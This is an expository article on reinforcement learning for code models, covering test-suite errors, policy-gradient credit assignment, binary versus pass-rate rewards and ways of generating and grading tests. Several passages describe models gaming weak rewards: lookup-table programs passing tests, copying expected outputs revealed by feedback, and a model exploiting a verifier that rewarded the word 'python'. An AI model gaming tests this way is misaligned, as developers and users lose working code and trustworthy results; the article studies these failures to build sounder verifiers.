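For the final version of CodeContests, the group created new tests by altering existing inputs. They dropped problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. They also dropped problems whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES", for example, could pass them.

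The drop from 62% to 4% is too large to be chance, but the 4% is two programs out of 50, and the true figure could plausibly be above 10%. The 4% also applies only to the validation problems. The group did not filter the 13,328 training problems this way, and each had about half as many tests. The rates for different datasets aren't strictly comparable, because the model made a million attempts per problem on CodeContests and 200 on HumanEval, and more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

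In more recent measurements, a smaller but still substantial share of known wrong solutions pass the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra tests lowered the mean share across 257 problems from 8.27% to 2.11%. The median was only 0.60% before the extra tests, so most of the wrong solutions that passed came from a minority of problems with very weak tests.

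In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared the tests in MBPP, about three per task, with the roughly 105 extra tests per task in MBPP+. Of the programs by a small Qwen model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. To check whether such programs were really wrong, Zhang audited all 2,821 that had earned a reward during a training experiment. Only 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests were faulty, used inputs the task did not permit, assumed a convention the task left open, or ran into time and memory limits.

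That estimate started at 69% and fell as the audit found more reasons why the programs might not be at fault. MBPP+ comes from the same project as HumanEval+, so errors in the new tests may also explain some of the fall in scores that Liu and colleagues saw. Their corrected reference solutions should have prevented part of this problem, but a program is not necessarily wrong because a stricter suite rejects it.

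### Right programs that fail

Adding tests can replace false positives with false negatives. Li and colleagues examined only programs that had passed, so their count left out any correct programs that the new tests rejected. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked for both errors using 1.72 million contest submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. The tests in CodeContests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems. Even a model that wrote correct programs could almost never earn a reward on these problems.

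Wang and colleagues found two main causes. Many of the tests had invalid inputs, such as a graph with a cycle in a problem that rules cycles out. Only 67.1% of the generated tests satisfied the stated constraints, according to checking programs that a language model had written. The other cause was that some problems have several valid answers. A topological sort, for example, must order tasks so that each comes after the tasks it depends on. If there are ten tasks and none depends on another, all 3,628,800 orders are correct, but a test that stores one order as the expected output accepts only that order.

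Such problems need a custom checker, a small program that computes S(x, y) directly to decide whether an output satisfies the specification. Checkers can be faulty too. *CodeHacker* (2026) examined 1,000 contest problems of this kind and used refined checkers because weak ones had given false verdicts.

Rounding causes a similar problem. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and candidate D returns 0.15000000000000002 for [0.1, 0.2]. A test that requires exactly 0.15 rejects it, so tests on such numbers should allow a small tolerance. Tests can also reject correct answers because of their format. One contest problem that Li and colleagues reproduce accepts "YES", "yes" and "Yes" as the same answer, but a plain text comparison treats them as different.

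A correct program may fail a tight time limit because the grading machine is busy or because Python is slower than C++. If the test inputs are small, an inefficient program passes even though the specification requires a fast one. Small inputs are why 46% of the passing programs in the final CodeContests sample were wrong or too slow, although only 4% gave wrong answers.

Finally, some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random. The result may depend on the clock, a network connection or the order in which parallel processes finish. Because a binary reward requires every test to pass, a larger suite of such tests makes the reward less reliable. If each of 20 tests independently fails a correct program 1% of the time, the program passes all of them only 82% of the time.

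A test can also require something that the task description never mentions. The Qwen Team found software tasks whose tests passed only if the output contained a spelling mistake. Such defective tasks were much more common among tasks that a model never solved than among those it often solved, so a success rate of zero may indicate a defective task rather than a weak model.

### What the errors do to training

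Training reinforces incorrect code that passes the tests (a false positive) and penalizes correct code that fails them (a false negative). The harm depends largely on whether these errors are random.

Rad and colleagues analysed the random case. Let TPR be the chance that a correct program earns the reward and FPR the chance that a wrong one does. Their analysis predicts that the direction of learning depends on the difference,

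J = TPR − FPR.

If J is positive, training moves the model toward correct programs, and errors mainly slow training down. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. When the group trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, the model's accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

In the Bayes example, J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, even though nearly half of the rewarded programs are wrong. A correct attempt is still 20 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. But J does not capture every effect of verifier errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of these errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. They also report that with J at 0.3 in Rad's experiment, the model scored 14.6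 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

Errors in test suites are mostly not random. Candidate E passes its four tests every time, so more attempts will not average out the mistake. The risk of rewarding wrong code is greatest on hard problems. If 5% of attempts are correct and training compares attempts in groups of eight, 66% of the groups contain no correct program, and any reward in them goes to wrong code.

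Zhang tested the effect of such errors by training the same small model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones. Reward was also 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

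The weak tests did little harm here, probably because they rewarded mistakes the model was already making and training did not make those mistakes more common. The experiment covered only 400 training steps and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger model or a longer run could give different results. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the worst damage occurs when a model can learn to trigger a false positive reliably. In one experiment on arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

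False negatives usually do less harm, but they waste attempts and can teach a model to avoid correct solutions. In a study of mathematics training that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

Wang and colleagues reduced both kinds of error. They kept problems whose new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Compared with training on the original CodeContests tests, this raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

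## Turning test results into a change in the model

A reward is a single number for a whole program, which may be hundreds of tokens long. The training algorithm has to determine from that number which tokens to make more likely and which less likely.

### From a score to an update

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes program y for task x, and R(x, y) for the reward that program earns. Training tries to maximize J, the average reward over the model's own programs. Nobody can differentiate a test suite, because a program either passes a test or fails it, with no slope in between. The model's probabilities, however, do change smoothly with its parameters, and that is enough. The gradient of the average reward is

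∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest, and E is the average over programs sampled from the model. This formula is called the policy gradient. The term log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the program's tokens. Imitation also increases this sum for a reference program, but the policy gradient uses programs the model wrote and multiplies each program's update by its reward.

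Raw rewards work poorly as multipliers for the model's updates. If every reward were either 10 or 11, each update would strongly reinforce whatever program the model wrote, good or bad. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for the task, and use the remainder, called the advantage. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the program being scored, subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes individual updates less noisy.

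Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. With large language models, the critic takes up a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from 2024, does without one and compares programs written for the same task:

1. Sample a group of programs for the task, for example 16.
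2. Run each program on the tests and record its reward r.
3. Compute each program's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Adjust the parameters to raise the probability of each token in programs with a positive advantage and lower it in programs with a negative one, in proportion to A.

The updated model then writes new programs, and the cycle repeats. Some developers use each batch of programs for several updates. PPO and GRPO then limit how far the model moves on old data by ignoring further gains once a probability has changed by more than a set amount, often around 20%. Many developers also add the KL penalty described earlier.

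### The median candidates as a group

Suppose the model writes candidates A, B, C and D for the `median` task. With a binary reward, their rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so D's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. The same calculation for the other rewards gives these advantages:

| Reward | A (syntax error) | B (crashes) | C (3 of 4 tests) | D (correct) |
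|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Pass rate | −0.98 | −0.98 | +0.70 | +1.26 |
| CodeRL's scale | −1.03 | −0.50 | −0.10 | +1.63 |

With the pass-rate reward, C scores above the group's mean of 0.44, so training reinforces C even though it is wrong. CodeRL's scale also ranks the failures, but the gap between C and D is much larger, and C scores just below the mean.

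Now suppose the model writes A, B and two copies of C. With a binary reward, all four programs get 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the pass-rate reward, A and B have advantages of −1 and both copies of C have +1. CodeRL's scale now also gives each copy of C a positive advantage, +0.87. Any reward that ranks C above A and B will train the model toward C when the group contains nothing better.

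It isn't obvious whether that push is harmful. C has the same first two lines as D and needs only a case for even lengths, so a model that often writes C may soon write D, but it may also just keep writing C.

As a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO can give a small difference in test results the same weight as a large one. If two programs in a group of four passed 50% of the tests and the other two passed 52%, their advantages would still be −1 and +1, the same as if two had passed no tests and two had passed all of them.

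Every token in a program gets the same advantage, but comparing programs can still locate a mistake because the net push is concentrated where the programs diverge. All four candidates begin with `def median(xs):`. Under the binary reward, that line gets −0.58 three times and +1.73 once, which cancel out. B, C and D then share the line `s = sorted(xs)` and the text up to `len(`, where B writes `sx` and gets −0.58, while C and D write `xs` and get +1.15 between them. One line later, C writes `return` and gets −0.58, and D writes `if` and gets +1.73.

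Real programs rarely line up this neatly. Sixteen attempts at a hard problem may share little beyond the opening line, so training penalizes correct lines in failing programs and reinforces useless lines in passing ones. Working out which tokens caused a program to pass or fail is called credit assignment, and much of the early research on code models was about improving it.

### Credit and blame within a program

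CodeRL used a critic for this purpose, a small network that Le and colleagues trained to predict which of the four outcomes on their scale a program would have. The training algorithm multiplied each token's update by the probability that the critic gave to the program's actual outcome at that token. In B, for example, a good critic should give a crash a high probability only once it has seen `sx`, so the tokens before it would be penalized less. As a baseline, CodeRL used the reward of the program that the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

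Before this stage of training, the model solved 2.00% of APPS problems at pass@1. Training with both the critic and the baseline raised this to 2.20%, a gain of about ten problems out of 5,000. Other versions of the training made the model worse. It solved 1.62% without the critic, 1.64% with a simple rule that gave later tokens less weight, and 1.64% when trained on reward alone, without continued imitation of reference programs.

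Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched to PPO and tried to make the reward more informative. Their system, PPOCoder, adds two scores between 0 and 1 to CodeRL's reward, measuring how much of the reference program's syntax tree and how much of its data flow the model's program reproduces. This brings back some of the problems of imitation. A failing program that scores 0.7 on both measures earns −0.3 + 1.4 = 1.1, more than a correct program with nothing in common with the reference.

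PPOCoder scored 1.74% on APPS, and CodeRL scored 1.71%. Shojaee and colleagues reported a clearer lead on MBPP, where PPOCoder solved 68.2% of problems in 80 tries and CodeRL solved 63.0%. However, *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two systems and reported 68.1% for CodeRL, eliminating the lead.

RLTF uses the line numbers in Python's error messages. For an undefined name, a bad index or a division by zero, it penalizes only the tokens on the line that caused the error, so in B it would penalize only `n = len(sx)`. For timeouts and runaway recursion, it penalizes the whole program, because no single line is at fault. It adds a pass-rate term, −0.3 + 1.3 × (fraction of tests passed), which gives C 0.675. Unlike CodeRL, which learned from programs collected in advance, RLTF keeps sampling new programs from the current model.

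Each addition raised pass@1 on APPS slightly, from 1.30% with imitation alone to 1.37% with CodeRL's scale, 1.41% with line penalties and 1.45% with the pass-rate term as well. The total gain was seven or eight problems out of 5,000. Pass@1000 rose more, from 17.80% to 19.92%.

Line penalties can help only with errors that have a line number. Program C runs normally and returns a wrong answer, so Python reports no faulty line. Even when a program crashes, the mistake may not be on the reported line. It may be on an earlier line that computed a bad index, for instance. Liu and colleagues found that after training, fewer programs crashed but more ran and failed their tests. They conclude that errors of meaning remain harder to fix.

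*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made two other changes. One was to mask the tokens of code that never ran, which excluded them from the update. If every test for `median` used a list of odd length, D's last line would never run, and without masking, its tokens would get credit for a success they did not contribute to.

If a program needs five conditional statements and the model gets each right half the time, it will get all five right in only one attempt in 32. StepCoder therefore shortens the task at first by giving the model most of a reference solution and asking it to write only the end. Each time the model succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional statement, until the model writes the whole program from the description.

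Dou and colleagues compared several methods on the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, using a cleaned version of APPS with 7,456 problems.

| Training method | Problems solved at pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 29.2% |
| Imitation | 29.8% |
| Plain PPO | 31.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| StepCoder, masking only | 34.6% |
| StepCoder, shorter tasks only | 35.5% |
| StepCoder, both | 36.1% |

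In StepCoder's experiments, changing the reward, as PPOCoder and RLTF do, added at most one point to plain PPO's score. Making the tasks easier at first by shortening them added 3.8 points. StepCoder ran the competing methods itself, which may have favoured its own method. Its shorter tasks also require a reference solution for every problem.

Another approach is to train a separate reward model that scores each line of code. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) uses these scores as rewards in PPO. According to a review of related work in *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026), this method labels lines automatically by altering them and compiling the altered code, and it outperforms rewards for the final outcome alone, especially on complex tasks.

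This is difficult because a line is rarely right or wrong by itself. The line `return s[n // 2]` appears in both C and D, but it is a mistake only in C, where nothing restricts it to odd lengths. A learned score is also a prediction, and predictions about code are often wrong. Bruches and colleagues built a model that predicts, without running anything, whether a new unit test will work and improve a test suite. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.69.

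### Several attempts with feedback

The methods so far score a program that the model writes in one attempt. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets the model revise its program. The system runs each program on a few public tests. If any fail, it adds the results and error messages to the conversation and the model tries again, for up to three attempts in total. When the public tests pass or the attempts run out, the system also runs hidden tests on the last program. The reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code.

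The hidden tests are needed because the feedback reveals the expected outputs of the other tests. If those tests determined the reward, a model could copy the outputs into its next attempt and produce something like candidate E.

RLEF raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's solve rate on CodeContests from 27.5% to 40.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. Most of the gain came from learning to use the feedback. When the models wrote three independent programs without seeing any test results, training raised the larger model's score only from 26.2% to 30.3% and lowered the smaller model's from 11.8% to 9.7%.

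Before training, models gained little from feedback. GPT-4o solved 24.3% of problems with feedback and 25.3% with independent attempts, and the untrained Llama models often repeated their previous program. To check that the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with feedback from an unrelated problem, and the models became much worse at repairing their code.

The benefit of training shrinks when the model gets many tries. With 100 responses per problem, from which the system could select ten, the larger model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that training made the model's programs less varied, as others have found with reinforcement learning.

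RLEF's reward is nearly binary, so it doesn't solve the problem of the group A, B, C, C. If every rollout on a task fails, the rewards still don't show which failures came closest to passing.

### Binary or pass-rate reward

Several developers have used a pass-rate reward, which seems an obvious way to learn from groups in which every program fails. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works better than a binary reward with everything else held constant.

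The study trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and the practice site LeetCode. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem, or about 786,000 programs per run. There was no KL penalty, and each program contributed to only one update. On one model, the study also tried RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. The results are for 403 problems not used in training.

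| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

At pass@1, three of the four comparisons differ by roughly one problem or less, and the fourth favours the binary reward by about nine problems. At pass@16, the binary reward scores higher in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. None of these gaps is large, but they don't support the idea that partial credit helps in the end.

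Partial credit helped early on. With GRPO, the first model improved faster under the pass-rate reward but then lost its lead. With RLOO, the early advantage was weaker, perhaps because RLOO doesn't magnify small differences between failing programs. The model also solved nearly the same problems under both rewards. With GRPO, the outcomes matched on 97% of the training tasks.

The group tried two variants on the first model. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

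Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate is almost binary because programs tend to pass either all the tests or none. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, and 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

They then examined the direction of the updates. They took 392 tasks from early in training on which all 16 programs had failed and for which a stronger model could supply a correct solution. For each task, they made one small update using the pass-rate advantages and measured how much the probability of the correct solution changed. On average, it barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, the correct solution's probability rose clearly. When they made updates based on one program at a time, some failing programs moved the model toward the correct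 solution and others moved it away. The first change was small because these effects largely cancelled.

The underlying problem is that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In one task, the program has to compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program used a better approach but had a small bug and passed fewer tests, so it received a lower pass-rate reward than the first program, whose approach was a dead end. Similarly, in the `median` task, C and a lookup table that stores three of the four answers both pass three of the four tests, but only C is close to D.

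To estimate how common this is, the group asked a language model to compare each failing program with the correct solution. The model sorted the failures into near misses, which a small repair could plausibly fix, and dead ends, which had the wrong algorithm, an inefficient method or code fitted to the tests. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 tasks, training would have encouraged at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss.

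The 36.5% figure varied fairly little, from 28.8% to 37.4%, when the group changed the instructions and the judging model, but the 57.4% figure fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The conflict is real, but its true rate may be much lower than the headline figure. The study also covered only contest-style Python problems and algorithms without a critic, and the group did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.

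### A dense reward that did help

A few months earlier, *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported clear gains from partial credit, using a method that differs from a plain pass-rate reward in several ways.

VeRPO weights each test by how rarely the current group of attempts passes it. If a share ρ of the attempts pass a test, its weight is exp(−2ρ), so a test that every attempt passes counts for 0.14 and one that no attempt passes counts for 1. VeRPO then divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so that many easy tests can't outweigh a single hard one. It adds the resulting advantage to a second one based on the binary outcome, and divides neither by the standard deviation.

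In the group A, B, C, D, half the programs pass each of the three odd-length tests, and a quarter pass the even-length one. Under VeRPO's formula, the three easier tests are worth 0.12 each and the harder one is worth 0.61. C earns 0.37 and D earns 0.97, so C gets 38% of D's partial credit instead of 75%. With the binary outcome included, C's total advantage is −0.21 and D's is +1.35. VeRPO therefore discourages C, while the pass-rate reward encourages it. In the group A, B, C, C, VeRPO still encourages C, but with an advantage of 0.18 instead of 1.

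Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 contest problems. When the model had one attempt per problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by 1.26 points on average across six benchmarks. When it had up to four attempts with feedback, the gain was 3.13 points on average and 8.83 on Codeforces problems. They identified where the gain came from by removing parts of the method and testing the model with several attempts.

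| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward with ordinary GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Raw pass rate only | 29.64% | 33.36% |
| VeRPO's binary part only | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| VeRPO's binary part plus raw pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07% | 40.44% |

The raw pass rate alone did better than the binary reward on Codeforces and worse on LiveCodeBench, and results on the other benchmarks were just as mixed. This fits what Li and colleagues found. About a third of the gain on Codeforces required no partial credit and presumably came from not dividing by the standard deviation and from VeRPO's small discount on solutions that need more attempts.

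The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues replaced the binary reward with partial credit, while VeRPO keeps the binary reward and adds partial credit to it. In one variant, Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, but the weights were fixed. VeRPO recalculates its weights as the model improves and corrects them for groups of similar tests. This correction seems important, because without it the difficulty weights did no better on most benchmarks than VeRPO's binary reward alone.

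VeRPO's gain was also largest when the model made several attempts, a setting that Li and colleagues didn't test. Partial credit for each attempt can show which revision made progress. With a single attempt, the gain was modest, and VeRPO's results come from only one base model. A binary reward is therefore still a sensible default for single attempts, and a raw pass rate is hard to justify as a replacement.

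Wang and colleagues also compared VeRPO with a learned reward model for code. With single attempts, the reward model scored 2.18 points lower than VeRPO on average. With several attempts, training with the reward model collapsed after about 190 updates, while the two methods based on running tests remained stable.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

In VeRPO's experiments with several attempts, 60% to 70% of the groups gave no signal under the binary reward because all their rollouts had the same outcome, so the computation spent writing and testing those programs was wasted. VeRPO's partial credit reduced the share of such groups to below 25%. Developers can also avoid much of the waste by choosing different tasks.

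If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of n independent rollouts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 16 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% |

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A single success is also some evidence that the task isn't defective.

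One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, probably because further improvement on that task is worth less than progress on a harder one. The task would still provide a training signal at that point, since nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain a failure.

A task's difficulty changes as the model learns, so developers have to keep measuring it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The tasks at 0% are useless at first, but some become solvable after the model has trained on the others.

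## Where the tests come from

Every training task needs tests, but the web has far more programming problems and solutions than test suites strict enough to expose wrong programs. Developers can use tests that people have written, create new inputs and run a trusted solution to get the expected outputs, or have a language model write the tests.

### Tests written by people

Contest organizers write very thorough tests because contestants submit many programs that are nearly right. When *HARDTESTGEN* removed 60% of the official tests for 500 AtCoder contest problems, the share of passing programs that were correct fell by only 0.63%.

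Most official tests are secret, however. A developer can submit a program to the contest site for an official verdict, but this is much too slow for training, which can involve hundreds of thousands of programs. Software projects come with tests too, but each project's tests check only its own code and need its files and tools to run.

### New inputs for a trusted solution

Accepted solutions are easier to get than official tests, and a developer who has one needs only new inputs to make more tests. AlphaCode's developers made many of their inputs by mutation, which means making small changes to existing ones. Another method is to generate inputs at random within the problem's limits.

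Random inputs rarely expose a fault that appears only on inputs with a special structure. In one problem from *HARDTESTGEN*, a program must compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node up to the root. In a random tree these walks are short, so the program finishes quickly. If the tree is a single chain of 100,000 nodes, the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time, but a random generator will almost never produce such a chain.

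The *HARDTESTGEN* pipeline was built to find such inputs. It starts with 47,100 contest problems and drops those that have no accepted solution or don't use plain text input and output, which leaves 32,500. For each problem, GPT-4o writes inputs in several ways:

- It writes ten small inputs directly, modelled on the examples in the problem.
- It writes a program that generates random inputs within the stated limits. If the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", it writes a generator for each category.
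- It describes some flawed solutions, works out what would break them or slow them down, and writes generators for those inputs. The long chain is an input of this kind.

GPT-4o also writes a validator to remove inputs that break the problem's rules and, for about a quarter of the problems, a custom checker. The pipeline then runs up to eight accepted solutions and keeps the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The final set has 26,600 problems, with an average of 39 tests each. Writing the tests costs about $0.23 per problem.

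To grade the tests, the researchers collected programs that a small Qwen model wrote for 1,253 problems and obtained official verdicts on each program. They compared their tests with those in CodeContests and in TACO, another large collection of contest problems. The middle columns give the share of passing programs that were correct according to the official verdicts.

| Tests | Correct among passing, average | Correct among passing, hardest problems | Correct programs that pass |
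|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| *HARDTESTGEN*, direct inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| With random generators | 64.7% | 47.7% | 92.0% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

The inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly were the weakest tests. Most of the improvement came from having it write programs that generate inputs, which can be far larger than those a model can reliably write out. Even with the full set of tests, almost half of the programs that passed on the hardest problems were wrong, partly because few of the model's attempts at those problems were correct.

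The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own stricter tests. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 went from 38.5% before training to 37.0% with TACO's tests and 39.4% with the stricter ones. Pass@10 went from 56.2% to 57.1% and 64.8%, respectively. Compared with the model trained on TACO's tests, the model trained on the stricter tests solved two or three more problems at pass@1 and eight more at pass@10. Zhang found almost no benefit from stricter tests for MBPP, but MBPP problems are much easier, and weak tests do more damage when most attempts are wrong. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is weak because it comes from only 105 problems and one training run per test set.

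### Tests written entirely by a model

Most programming tasks outside contests don't come with accepted solutions. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built tests without such solutions, starting with 124,000 Python questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question as a clear, self-contained problem and wrote about 20 tests for it, including the expected outputs, without running any code.

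Many of these outputs were wrong. To filter them, the pipeline had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write one solution to each problem, then deleted every test that this solution failed. It also dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 problems and 1.38 million tests, about 16 per problem.

This filter checks whether two models agree, and both can make the same mistake. Suppose both use the upper of the two middle values as the median of an even-length list, as candidate C does. A test that expects 3 for [1,2,3,4] then survives, and D fails it. If only the solver makes this mistake, the filter deletes the correct test, which expects 2.5, and C may pass all the remaining tests.

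Model-written tests also tend to use small inputs, because the model has to work out each expected output itself. *HARDTESTGEN* applied AceCoder's method to a problem about choosing a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each. No test had more than five of either, so a program too slow for the real limits passed. A method called ALGO has the model write a slow brute-force solution, which is easier to get right than a fast one, and runs it to compute the expected outputs.

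Training on AceCoder's tests helped the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no instruction training, much more than the instruction-trained version. After 80 updates, the base version rose from 53.0% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 44.4% to 52.3% on average across several benchmarks, but it didn't improve on the harder LiveCodeBench. The instruction-trained version's average rose only from 55.2% to 55.9%. Much of the base version's gain therefore probably came from abilities that ordinary instruction training also brings out.

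Writing a test that exposes a given fault was still hard for models in mid-2025. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B exposed 43.8% of the faulty programs and GPT-4.1 exposed 36.5%, well behind human experts. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. Newer models write better tests. When Claude 4 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o in *HARDTESTGEN*, the share of passing programs that were correct rose from 84.2% to 93.2% on the hardest of 500 AtCoder problems.

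### Grading a test suite

The *HARDTESTGEN* comparison needed thousands of programs with official verdicts. Without these, developers can grade a test suite using a single correct program.

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches (the paths it can take at a condition) that the tests run. The three odd-length tests for `median` never run D's last line, and adding [1,2,3,4] brings line coverage to 100%. But a test that only requires `median(xs)` to return something covers the same lines as one that checks the value. Tests with full coverage can also miss slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Tests can easily cover every line in a few steps, but triggering the method's slowest case takes two consecutive Fibonacci numbers.

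Mutation testing measures more directly whether the tests catch mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here are four mutants of D.

| Change to D | First test that catches it |
|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `xs` | [3,1,2] |
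| `==` becomes `!=` | [3,1,2] |
| `+` becomes `-` | [1,2,3,4] |
| the last `n // 2` becomes `n - 2` | none |

The mutation score is 75%, despite full coverage. The last mutant survives because 4 // 2 and 4 − 2 are both 2. A test with [1,2,3,4,5,6] would catch it. Some mutants are impossible to catch because they behave exactly like the original program, as when `==` becomes `>=` in D. Even tests with a perfect mutation score can't rule out a lookup table like E.

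*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which mutation scores predicted fault detection better than coverage did. Bruches and colleagues describe a project at Meta in which engineers accepted many model-written tests that raised the mutation score without adding any line coverage. The drawback of mutation scoring is the compute needed to run the tests on every mutant.

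Both measures can also serve as rewards for training a model to write tests. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, used branch coverage and found that their model wrote tests for ordinary inputs and neglected unusual ones. They changed the reward for a coverage of c to

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

which gives most of the reward for the last few branches. With α = 3, for example, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10.

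Huang and colleagues gave the mutation score 80% of the weight in their reward and the share of tests that a correct program passes the other 20%. They added a bonus for test suites that no other suite in the same group matched or beat on both mutants caught and number of tests. The 4-billion-parameter model they trained with this reward caught 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. The strongest earlier method caught 31.3% with 4.67 tests, and a 27-billion-parameter model without this training caught 30.5%.

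### Training a program writer and a test writer together

A fixed test suite can't adapt to the mistakes a model makes as it improves. Several groups therefore train a test writer alongside the program writer. In CURE, a system from 2025, one model writes both the programs and the tests, and it learns each task from the results of the other, without a reference solution. After training, the model writes many programs and many tests for a problem and submits the program that passes the most tests.

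CURE's test writer is given only the problem description. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail on a problem about finding the smallest radius at which a row of lanterns lights a whole street. CURE's programs often checked the gaps between lanterns and the right end of the street but not the left end. For a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, such a program returns 1 when the answer is 8. A test writer that isn't given the program is unlikely to put every lantern near the right end, so the wrong program can pass its tests.

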